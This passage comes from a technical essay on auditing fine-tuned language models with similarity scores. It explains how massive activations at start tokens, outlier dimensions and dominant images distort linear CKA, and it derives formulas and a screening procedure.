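Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. In the early layers that create massive activations, the feed-forward part works as an amplifier for one particular direction $s$. If $h$ is the normalized input for a token, Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that the output in an affected dimension is approximately

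$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is far larger than in ordinary dimensions. A token that points along $s$ gets an enormous output, and most other tokens get almost none. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. The four massive values in LLaMA2-7B fit this account. They are 2,622 and 1,547 in one pair and 802 and 477 in the other, and the ratio within each pair is about 1.7.

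The start token points along $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens, and the first token has none before it. The same fixed linear map therefore acts on the first token of every prompt and turns it towards $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item at the first position in turn. In all seven models, more than 98 per cent of the items became extreme there, though they rarely did so at later positions.

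Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* by forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. Massive activations appeared there in all five models they tried, though more weakly in Mistral-7B. They also fed models text made of a single repeated token. Averaging over identical tokens gives the same result as attending to one alone, and in Llama-3.2-3B every position became extreme. If prompts in a probe set open with a long run of one token, the set can therefore contain many more extreme rows than prompts.

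Some models also place a special marker, called BOS ("beginning of sequence"), at the start of every text. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama and Mistral models use such a marker, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. Peng and colleagues measured the share of attention heads, the units that compute attention, that gave the first position more than 30 per cent of their attention. From the third layer onwards, this share was 95 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B with or without the marker. In Mistral-7B, removing the marker reduced it from 88 to 2 per cent.

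If the reference model's software adds the marker and the fine-tuned model's does not, a Mistral start token may have extreme activations in only one of the two models. An auditor could mistake this difference for an effect of fine-tuning, even though it comes from the software.

### Attention sinks and the function of massive activations

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its content. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that over 95 per cent of extreme activations occur at tokens that are also sinks. One explanation for sinks is that every attention head must distribute a total weight of 1, even when no earlier token is useful to it, and can do so harmlessly by putting that weight on a token with a constant vector.

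Trained models depend on these constants. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent, close to guessing on several. Setting the same activations to their average over many texts had almost no effect. The model's accuracy evidently depends on these activations being large, but not on how they vary with the input.

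*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports how setting the massive values in Qwen2.5-7B to zero affects perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Doing this before the last matrix of the feed-forward part raised perplexity only from 6.5 to 6.6, but doing it after that matrix raised it above 70,000. According to the paper, both steps keep the large values out of the residual stream, so it is hard to see why only the second should ruin the model.

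Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether a model could do without massive activations. Adding a normalization step at the end of each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Sinks were almost as common as before, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that letting a model scale down its attention output also reduces massive activations.

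Vemula (2026) argues the opposite in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. Vemula gave small models a protected channel for their final answer, and they still developed start-token outliers there. But the experiment also included models with normalized attention inputs, which predicted text about as well as the others. In the larger of these, the dominant dimension was no longer concentrated on the start token. The outliers were also only tens of times the median, compared with thousands of times in large models.

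The training-from-scratch results seem more persuasive to me than Vemula's.

Existing models rely on massive activations, but a model trained differently can perform just as well with much smaller ones. Auditors of newer architectures should therefore check for massive activations rather than assume they are present.

### Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension has large activations for most tokens, unlike a massive activation, which occurs at only a few, so it appears as an extreme column in the activation matrix. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ranked all activations in a layer by absolute size and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation over 50,000 texts fell in the top 1 per cent. Eight models had between 4 and 38 such dimensions in the last layer, out of several thousand.

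These dimensions mostly help a model predict common words. Setting all 38 to zero in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its next-token prediction accuracy from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent and made it predict a wider variety of tokens. Setting 38 randomly chosen dimensions to zero made practically no difference.

Massive activations fade in the last layers, where outlier dimensions are most common. The two also rarely occur in the same columns. Using an older definition of outlier dimensions, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none contained massive activations.

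Outlier dimensions can still affect a score after centring, because many of them vary across inputs. Macocco and colleagues found that they often rise or fall with the frequency of the word the model is about to predict. In a last-layer comparison, some of the similarity between two models may therefore reflect only that both predict common words in the same places.

### Measured sizes, and why they disagree

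The largest activation differs between models by a factor of several hundred in published measurements, partly because researchers sampled different tokens.

| Model | Largest activation | Tokens measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 30 to 40 | chosen words | Li and Subramani |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 300 | includes start token | Raman and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | 450 | includes start token | Raman and colleagues |
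| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | includes start token | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | includes start token | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | includes start token | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 8,000 | chosen words | Li and Subramani |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,057 | includes start token | Raman and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-70B | over 15,000 | includes start token | Sun, Chen and colleagues |

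In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded activations only at the nouns, verbs and adjectives they were studying, which probably explains their low figure for Llama. Llama's BOS marker takes the first position, so their sample never includes the start token. Raman and colleagues measured 300 at that token in Llama 3.1, the only 8-billion-parameter Llama that Li and Subramani list. Qwen has no BOS marker, so the first word of a sentence can be the start token and enter the sample.

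The same difference may explain another of their results. In the middle layer of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one principal component accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variance, so the participation ratio was at most 1.23. Llama-3.1-8B needed 2,051 components to reach 90 per cent. These figures don't establish that Llama's activations are safe to compare without screening, because a matrix that includes its start tokens could look quite different.

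A rough calculation for LLaMA2-13B shows how one component can take over. The two massive values at the start token, 1,264 and 781, give that row a length of about 1,490. Suppose an ordinary row has a length of about 50, which is plausible for 5,120 entries with a median size of 0.4. The start-token row is then $R = 30$ times as long as the others. If a share $f$ of the rows are identical start-token rows, and the others scatter around zero, the start tokens account for this share of the variance:

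$$\frac{fR^2}{fR^2+1}$$

With 40-token prompts, $f$ is 1/40 and the result is 96 per cent. A cell 3,000 times the median makes its row only 30 times as long as the others, because every row's length also includes thousands of ordinary entries. A cut-off designed for cells is therefore far too high for rows.

### Averaging over tokens that include the first

When an auditor averages each prompt's tokens, the start token affects every row. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that averaging over all tokens in models such as Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini gave almost any two words, even a random pair, a cosine similarity of about 1.000. The first token dominated both averages, so Cárdenas Piepereit excluded it from the rest of the study.

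It takes surprisingly little to produce this effect. Suppose two texts share the same start-token vector, which is $R$ times as long as the vectors of the $k$ other tokens in each text. If those other vectors point in unrelated directions, the cosine between the two averages is about

$$\frac{R^2}{R^2+k}$$

With nine other tokens, this is 0.990 for $R=30$ and 0.999 for $R=100$, although the texts have nothing else in common.

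For linear CKA, centring would solve the problem if the start token contributed equally to every average, but its contribution depends on prompt length. A value of 2,557 adds 128 to the average of a 20-token prompt and 64 to that of a 40-token prompt, while ordinary entries are below 1. The affected column then mainly reflects prompt length, and because prompt lengths are the same for both models, this alone will make their similarity score high. Using prompts of equal length reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the value still varies between texts with a standard deviation of 141, or about 3.5 after division by 40.

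Excluding the first token may not be enough. Cárdenas Piepereit excluded it when comparing the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, and CKA was still about 0.01 for the trained models, compared with 0.8 for copies with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this reversal of the expected order to a few very large dimensions in the trained models. An auditor should therefore screen the columns even after removing all start tokens.

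### What fine-tuning does to extreme activations

Researchers know little about whether fine-tuning keeps, moves or removes extreme activations. Most of the available evidence comes from comparing finished models rather than following individual activations through training.

The evidence suggests that extreme activations usually persist after fine-tuning. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at the same types of token in LLaMA2-7B and its chat version. An and colleagues report extreme activations in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. In Li and Subramani's data, one component still accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B after instruction tuning.

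There are also reasons to expect the same dimensions to remain extreme during fine-tuning. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest dimensions at the sink token were different in every run. In the run they followed closely, these dimensions were settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps, long before any fine-tuning would start. Peng and colleagues add that a long vector is hard to turn. The same sideways change alters the direction of a vector 30 times as long by only a thirtieth as much.

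The size of extreme activations is less certain than their position. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, controls how large massive activations become. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, training without weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but hardly changed the model's performance, with perplexity rising only from 10.1 to 10.4. These results come from pretraining, and a short fine-tune may have a much smaller effect.

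*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B with the original. The raw activations remained stable. The study also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few learned patterns, called features. The similarity of these features fell steadily as fine-tuning progressed. Large values that stay the same could help explain the contrast, since they can keep a cosine near 1 while smaller entries change, but the study did not isolate extreme activations.

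Until someone measures this directly, it is sensible to start by assuming that a fine-tuned model and its reference share most of their extreme rows. If they do, the usual danger is that the audit will miss changes in the fine-tuned model.

### The screening procedure

An auditor should run the following checks on both models, at every layer the audit will report. They also work for image networks, where individual images can dominate a score.

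1. Compute the length of every row before centring and divide it by the median length. Sort the results and look for a gap between the longest rows and the rest. McClendon and colleagues measure such gaps between dimensions by the largest ratio between neighbours in the sorted list, and the same measure works for rows.

2. Compute each column's variance and the median of its absolute values. The variance identifies columns that swing widely, and the median identifies columns that are large but nearly constant. For each suspicious column, divide its average size at the start token by its average size over all tokens, a statistic that Vemula uses. In 40-token prompts, the result is close to 40 for a column that is large only at the start token and about 1 for a typical outlier dimension.

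3. List the 20 or so largest cells, with their rows, columns and ratios to the median cell. McClendon and colleagues warn that the 2024 definition misses the same pattern in small models, where the values are lower, so the ratios matter more than whether a cell exceeds 100.

4. Centre the matrix and compute the first principal component's share of the variance. A share of 90 per cent means that linear CKA depends almost entirely on one direction.

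5. Compute the participation ratio with all rows, then remove the longest rows, centre again and recompute it. In the four-input example with one extreme cell, removing input 3 raises the ratio from 1.005 to 1.79, close to the original matrix's 1.88. Removing the same number of random rows gives a useful comparison.

6. List the flagged inputs and token positions for the two models side by side, to separate shared extremes from one-sided ones. Before attributing a one-sided extreme to fine-tuning, check that both models received exactly the same tokens, including any BOS marker.

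Taken together, the results distinguish the three kinds of extreme:

| Check | Extreme row | Extreme column | Extreme cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row lengths | one row stands out | all rows are similar | one row stands out |
| Columns | many have raised variance | one has a high variance or median | one has a high variance but an ordinary median |
| Largest cells | same row, many columns | same column, many rows | a single cell |
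| Participation ratio without the longest rows | rises | hardly changes | rises |

With one row per token, massive activations look like a mixture of these. The largest cells fall in one or two columns across hundreds of rows, which can make a column look extreme. The row lengths and the start-token ratio from the second check show that the column's values are ordinary in the other rows.

### Why cut-offs based on the mean and standard deviation fail

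A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. It fails here because extreme rows inflate both quantities. Suppose a share $f$ of the rows have length $M$ and the others have lengths close to zero. The mean is then $fM$ and the standard deviation is $M\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so each extreme row lies this many standard deviations above the mean:

$$\frac{M-fM}{M\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

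$M$ cancels out, so making the extreme rows longer does not make them easier to detect. With one start token in every 40 rows, each start token's row lies 6.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule flags them all. With one in every ten, each lies exactly 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule flags none of them, even if they are a million times as long as the other rows.

The largest rows can also hide smaller extremes. Take 1,000 rows in which 25 have length 1,000, one has length 100 and the rest have length 1. The mean length is 26 and the standard deviation is 156. The row of length 100 is only about half a standard deviation above the mean, although it is 100 times as long as a typical row. Dividing each length by the median, which is 1, makes this row easy to spot.

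The rule does work when extremes are rare enough. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found three entries, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, in a vector associated with the first position. Vectors in the smallest GPT-2 have 768 entries, and three equally large extremes would lie about 16 standard deviations out however large they were. The number of standard deviations therefore shows that these entries stand out, but is little guide to their size.

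Comparing each value with the mean alone has a similar limit. An and colleagues flag activations more than 1,000 times the mean absolute value, which works when a few cells among tens of thousands are extreme. The same threshold applied to row lengths could never flag start-token rows in 40-token prompts, because if one row in 40 is extreme, its length can be at most 40 times the mean.

The median is reliable only while fewer than half the rows are extreme. Two-token prompts reach that limit, and prompts made of one repeated token can exceed it. If most rows are extreme, the median row is extreme too, and the ordinary rows look unusual.

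## How far a few extreme points move linear CKA

An auditor can estimate how far extreme rows move the standard linear CKA score from three numbers given by the screening checks: the share of rows that are extreme, their length relative to the bulk, and the bulk's participation ratio. When the activation vectors of start tokens are as long as those in some language models, the score can contain almost no information about the other rows.

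### A fifth row in the four-point example

The square and the stretched square from the first worked example have a CKA of 0.86. Suppose we keep these four points the same but add a third dimension, in which they are all zero, and a fifth input. If the fifth input is at (0, 0, 10) in both models, the score rises to 0.99. If it is at (0, 0, 10) in the reference model and at (0, 0, 0) in the fine-tuned one, the score drops to 0.06.

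The arithmetic is short. After centring, a fifth row at (0, 0, 10) adds a second table of numbers to the original inner-product table. The squared entries of this added table sum to 6,400, compared with 32 for the square's own table and 272 for the stretched square's. The products of the two original tables sum to 80, as before. The two scores are therefore

$$\frac{80+6400}{\sqrt{(32+6400)(272+6400)}} = 0.99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{80}{\sqrt{(32+6400)\times 272}} = 0.06$$

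In the first, 6,400 swamps everything else above and below the line. In the second, it appears only below.

### The general formula

Suppose that a share $e$ of the $n$ rows is extreme and that these rows all lie at the same point. Let $s$ be the root-mean-square distance of the bulk rows from their mean. The extreme rows lie at distance $gs$ from that mean, in a direction $u$ orthogonal to every direction in which the bulk varies. We can set the bulk's mean to zero because centring removes any common shift.

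The mean of all rows is then $e\,g\,s\,u$. Subtracting it leaves each extreme row at $(1-e)\,g\,s\,u$ and shifts each bulk row by $-e\,g\,s\,u$. Let $z$ be a list with the entry $1-e$ for every extreme row and $-e$ for every bulk row. The centred inner-product matrix is

$$K = K_{\text{bulk}} + g^2s^2\,zz^\top$$

where $K_{\text{bulk}}$ holds the inner products among the bulk rows and zeros elsewhere. The second term has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single list.

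The extreme-point weight $r$ compares the sizes of the two terms. The squared entries of $z$ sum to $ne(1-e)$, so the second term has Frobenius norm $g^2s^2\,ne(1-e)$. The bulk's eigenvalues sum to $(1-e)ns^2$, and by the definition of the participation ratio the norm of $K_{\text{bulk}}$ is that sum divided by $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$. Dividing one norm by the other gives

$$r = g^2\,e\,\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

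The two terms do not interact. Multiplying them entry by entry and summing gives a multiple of $z^\top K_{\text{bulk}}\,z$, which is zero because the bulk rows sum to zero. The same holds when one term comes from the reference model and the other from the fine-tuned model. If $c$ is the CKA of the bulk alone, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the weights in the two models, the score on all rows is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{c + r_1r_2}{\sqrt{(1+r_1^2)(1+r_2^2)}}$$

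In the five-row example, $r_1$ is 14.1 and $r_2$ is 4.9, and the formula gives 0.99 again.

$r$ depends on squared length because CKA uses inner products. It depends on the participation ratio because CKA also squares the eigenvalues, so variance spread over many dimensions counts for less than the same variance along one. Extreme points therefore dominate CKA more easily when the bulk's variance is spread over many dimensions than when it is concentrated in a few.

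The first principal component's share of the variance is therefore a late warning that extreme rows dominate CKA. With a PR of 25, these rows already have as much weight in CKA as the bulk ($r=1$) when they account for 17 per cent of the variance. At 90 per cent, $r$ is 45.

### Shared and one-sided extremes

If the extreme rows have the same weight in both models, the formula simplifies to

$$1-\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1-c}{1+r^2}$$

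so the extremes shrink the bulk's distance from a perfect score by a factor of $1+r^2$. If they are extreme in only one model and sit at the bulk's mean in the other, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

The table applies the first expression to a model whose bulk changed a great deal and the second to one whose bulk hardly changed.

| Extreme-point weight $r$ | Changed bulk ($c$ = 0.30), shared extreme | Similar bulk ($c$ = 0.95), one-sided extreme |
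|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |

The score no longer distinguishes the two models at a weight of 1, and it ranks them in the wrong order at higher weights. A weight of 0.1 does little harm in either case.

The more rows there are, the longer an extreme row must be to reach a weight of 1. With a PR of 25, it must be about 3.6 times as long as a typical bulk row among 64 rows, 14 times among 1,000 rows, and 45 times among 10,000 rows.

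A single odd prompt can therefore distort CKA most in small pooled probe sets. In a set of 64 prompts with a PR of 16, a prompt whose activation vector is 10 times the typical length has a weight of 6.25. If the prompt is extreme in only one model, it lowers the measured CKA to 0.15 when the bulk CKA is 0.95. If it is extreme in both, it raises the measured CKA to 0.98 when the bulk CKA is 0.3.

Adding prompts dilutes a single odd row but not start tokens, because every new prompt brings another one. Their share of the rows depends only on prompt length. With 512-token sequences, start tokens whose norm is 100 times that of the other rows, and a PR of 25, the weight is 98, and linear CKA is 0.9999 even if the bulk CKA is only 0.2. Longer sequences reduce the weight very slowly, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take sequences of 500,000 tokens.

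When $r$ is large, an auditor cannot correct the score by solving the formula for $c$, even if they know $r$. In the start-token case, every value of $c$ from 0 to 1 gives a score between 0.9999 and 1, so rounding alone loses the information about $c$. The auditor therefore has to score the bulk separately.

### Realistic weights in language models

A length ratio of 100 is realistic. The main text of *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the start token of LLaMA3 8B a length around 100 times that of other tokens, and a figure caption gives around 1,000 times. Even the previous section's rough estimate of 30 for LLaMA2-13B gives a weight of 8.8 with 512-token sequences and a PR of 25, which is enough to raise a bulk CKA of 0.2 to 0.99.

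Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prove a result about a single prompt's activations before centring. Let $M$ be the squared length of the start token's row and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the other rows. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, be the share of $R$ that lies along the start token's direction. Then the largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

For a 512-token prompt whose start token has an activation 100 times as long as each of the others, $M/R$ is about 20, so one direction holds at least 95 per cent of the total squared length. The weight $r$ is about $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ times $M/R$, so the start token affects CKA even more than it affects the variance.

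They then removed the cause of the long start token in LLaMA3 8B by deleting only the first layer's feed-forward contribution to that token. The start token stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy of the singular values, a measure of how evenly variance is spread, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. With a length ratio of 2, the weight in the 512-token example would be at most 0.04, and the start tokens would hardly affect CKA. The deletion is stronger evidence than a correlation between long start tokens and low entropy, because it shows that one row per prompt caused the low entropy.

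The weight can change with the auditor's settings as well as with the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input includes the BOS marker. The three Gemma 3 models it tested have massive activations with or without the marker, but they are much smaller without it. In an audit of one of the older Gemma models, the weight could therefore be very large or small depending on whether the tokenizer is set to add the marker.

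*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same material in different languages, at matched token positions. Mistral-7B had a mean CKA of 0.9997 for English against French and German, which the paper interprets as real convergence between languages. If the matched positions included start tokens, then by the formula a weight of 52 would be enough to raise a bulk CKA of 0.2 to that score. But the paper also reports 0.65 for CodeLlama-7B on pairs of programming languages. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, whose start tokens are extreme, and including them would probably have pushed that score close to 1 too. So the Mistral result may well be genuine, and rescoring without the longest rows would settle it.

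In some comparisons of language-model layers, linear CKA depends on more than one component. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared successive layers and found sharp drops in CKA at layers 4 and 12 of one model. The first principal component stayed almost the same throughout, while the similarity of the top three components fell along with CKA. If the first component had had a weight of 50 or more, CKA would not have shown these drops. It is therefore worth measuring whether one component dominates a particular audit.

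As a precaution, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA. This lowers $g$ if large values in those dimensions make the extreme rows long, as they do in LLaMA2-7B. The paper chooses the dimensions using only the unperturbed activations. In a fine-tuning audit, choosing them from the base model alone would miss a dimension that became extreme only in the fine-tuned model.

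### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the extreme rows sit together. For start tokens this is close to the truth, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that the first token's direction is almost independent of the input. If the extreme rows point in different directions, their part of the inner-product matrix is spread out, and its norm is smaller. With $m$ extreme rows at right angles to one another, the weight falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$:

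$$r \approx \frac{g^2\,e\,\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With 500 start tokens among 20,000 rows, $g=30$ and a PR of 25, scattering would reduce the weight from 112 to 5. Even then, a shared set of extremes would raise CKA from a bulk value of 0.2 to 0.97, so scattering doesn't make the score safe.

The extreme direction may also overlap with the bulk. If a share $q$ of the bulk's variance lies along $u$, the factor $1+r^2$ under the square root becomes

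$$1 + r^2 + 2q\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

and the numerator gains a term that depends on whether the two models place the bulk rows similarly along their extreme directions. Relative to $r^2$, the extra term is about $2\alpha R/M$ in Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' notation. They found $\alpha R$ to be small compared with $M$ wherever massive activations were present, so the overlap should rarely matter there. In the 512-token example, with 4 per cent of the bulk's variance along $u$ and no agreement between the models along it, the score is 0.996 instead of 0.9999.

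In the one-sided case, the formula puts the row exactly at the bulk's mean in the other model. A real row would more likely have a typical length there, which corresponds to $g=1$. Setting $g=1$ makes little difference with thousands of rows, but with 64 prompts it raises the one-sided reading from 0.15 to about 0.21, which would still lead an auditor to the same wrong conclusion.

Linear CKA falls further when each model has its own extreme rows than when only one model has them. The extreme rows add a large factor to the denominator for each model, but the two rank-one terms barely overlap, so they add almost nothing to the numerator. With 64 prompts and a bulk CKA of 0.95, the score falls below 0.05 if a different prompt has weight 6.25 in each model.

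### The breakdown point

A single row can move linear CKA to either end of its range. If the row moves far away in both models, $r_1$ and $r_2$ go to infinity and the score approaches 1, whatever $c$ is. If it moves far away in one model and to the bulk's mean in the other, the score approaches 0. The breakdown point of linear CKA is therefore $1/n$ in both directions, the lowest possible value.

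*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, a much older measure of association between two sets of variables. When each set has only one variable, the RV coefficient is the square of the ordinary correlation, as *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) explains. Statisticians could therefore have predicted that linear CKA would share the ordinary correlation's well-known sensitivity to a few extreme points.

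Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, give an example of 20 points with a correlation of −0.258. Moving any one point to $(\gamma, \gamma)$ makes the correlation approach 1 as $\gamma$ grows. For two models with one-dimensional activations, the same change would raise linear CKA from 0.07 toward 1.

They nevertheless doubt that "breakdown" is a useful idea for correlations in general, because a correlation can reasonably reach the end of its range. In a second experiment they moved 14 of the 20 points, one at a time, until the rank correlation had risen from −0.332 to 1, and at every step the value suited the data. This is a good objection to definitions that count any correlation of 1 as a failure. It doesn't apply to linear CKA, because there a single row causes the change and the score no longer describes the other $n-1$ rows.

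Another convention avoids part of the dispute by considering only decreases in the similarity score. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) defines the breakdown value of a correlation as the smallest share of contamination that can turn a perfect correlation into zero or less. The counterpart for CKA is the smallest share that can lower the CKA between two identical models to 0, and one row is again enough.

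These worst cases let the row move in both models. In an audit the reference model is fixed, and only the fine-tuned model's row can change. As $r_2$ grows, the score then approaches

$$\frac{r_1}{\sqrt{1+r_1^2}}$$

which is close to 0 if the row is ordinary in the reference model and close to 1 if it is already extreme there. Fine-tuning can therefore ruin a good score by stretching any row, but a single stretched row of this kind can hide a changed bulk only where the reference model has an extreme row to match. In a language model with massive activations, every start token is such a row.

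### The theorem on moved points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a more general version of that limit. They start with a centred activation matrix $X$ and make a copy. In the copy, a subset $S$ containing a share $\rho$ of the rows stays where it is, and all other rows move a distance $d$ in the same direction. As $d$ grows, the CKA between $X$ and the copy approaches

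$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the rows in $S$, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all rows, and the participation ratio also covers all rows, not only the bulk. The limit does not depend on the direction of movement, so the theorem needs no orthogonality assumption. In the proof, the products between the original and the copy grow as $d^2$, and the squared inner products within the copy grow as $d^4$. CKA divides the first by the square root of the second, so $d$ cancels, leaving a constant.

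The theorem covers a single outlier when $S$ contains only one row. Moving every other row one way is the same, after centring, as moving that row the opposite way. The closed formula agrees with the theorem in this case. If the row has length ratio $g$ and weight $r_1$ in $X$, its squared length after centring is $(1-e)^2g^2s^2$. The average squared length divided by $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$ is $(1-e)s^2\sqrt{1+r_1^2}/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, where the last PR is the bulk's. Substituting both, with $\rho = e = 1/n$, gives

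$$\frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{(1-e)\,g^2\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}{\sqrt{1+r_1^2}} = \frac{r_1}{\sqrt{1+r_1^2}}$$

For an ordinary row, the limit is about $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}/n$. For two sets of activations that are identical in all the other rows, with 10,000 images and a PR of 25, that is 0.0005.

Davari and colleagues first tested the general result on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from a second cube 1.1 units away. They then moved the second cube's points as a block, which left the distances within each cube unchanged. Linear CKA between the old and new positions soon dropped below 0.2. This is consistent with the theorem, whose limit for this arrangement is about 0.11.

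They then took a nine-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded activations for 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output. Moving one image's activations far enough drastically lowered the CKA between the original and altered sets of activations. They describe the distance needed as relatively high. This fits the closed formula, since with 10,000 rows and a PR of, say, 25, one row must lie about 45 typical lengths out before it counts as much as the bulk.

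When Davari and colleagues moved a whole class of images, a shorter shift was enough to lower CKA. They chose a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped to about 0, although the same linear classifier could still separate the classes in both the original and shifted representations with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also point out that such a shift has no effect on the network's next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the shift. A low CKA may then correspond to no change in behaviour.

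All these shifts were artificial. Davari and colleagues write that they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work using it, and that some of the problematic changes need not arise in many applications. This caveat is reasonable for one-sided shifts of the size they tested, since nobody has shown that those are common after fine-tuning. It is less reassuring for shared extremes, which language models produce on ordinary text without any intervention.

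### Dominant images in trained networks

The best-documented case of naturally occurring extreme rows determining CKA results comes from image networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) mapped linear CKA between every pair of layers within a network. In very wide or deep networks, the map contained a large block of consecutive layers that looked nearly identical. One principal component held most of the variance in those layers, and removing it almost erased the block.

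In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced that component to particular images. They measured how far each image's activations lay along it. Most images had small values, but some had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant datapoints looked alike within a training run. They had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. Their activation vectors were also much longer than those of other images and pointed in similar directions, as assumed in the closed formula.

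To test whether these images caused the block, the researchers removed them from the probe set and recomputed the map. Removing the most dominant 10 per cent erased the block in all three training runs of a 164-layer network, and in one run 1 per cent was enough. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so 100 of them accounted for the entire block in that run. Ten per cent is 1,000 images, which is more than a few, but a larger group needs less extreme values to have the same effect. With a PR of 25, rows that make up a tenth of the data reach a weight of 1 at only 1.4 times the typical length.

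A second experiment confirmed that the background colour was responsible for the large activations. Nguyen and colleagues filled each image with the colour of its top-left pixel. In the run that favoured blue backgrounds, plain blue images produced even larger activations than the photographs they came from, while plain white images did not. In the run that favoured white, the reverse happened.

The different colours also explain why the block layers were very similar to one another within each network but very dissimilar between two networks trained from different seeds, which had seemed contradictory. Layers within a network share the same extreme images, which raises CKA, while the two networks have different extreme images, which lowers it. CKA was therefore too high within each network and too low between them, as the formula predicts for shared and non-matching extremes.

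The block is partly an artefact, but it also reflects real redundancy. The 2020 paper found that deleting some of the block's layers barely reduced accuracy, so those layers changed little that the network needed. CKA detected this redundancy through a small group of images, however, and could not show whether the layers treated the remaining images alike.

The finding most relevant to fine-tuning audits is that the block appeared early in training, but the images behind it kept changing until much later. When an image that dominated the finished network had an ordinary activation at an earlier stage, the representations from that stage looked very different from the final ones. If fine-tuning an image network changes its dominant images in the same way, some images will be extreme in only one of the two networks, and the auditor will get a misleadingly low score. Nguyen and colleagues did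 not test this, but they found that starting from a pretrained network made blocks weaker, though still visible in the largest network. Their experiments mainly covered large networks trained on small datasets, and they left language models to later work.

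## How the other similarity scores respond

Linear CKA is fragile because it squares the lengths of the rows and then squares the results. Other scores use length differently, so rows that dominate one score may barely affect another. Two cases from the previous section help to compare them:

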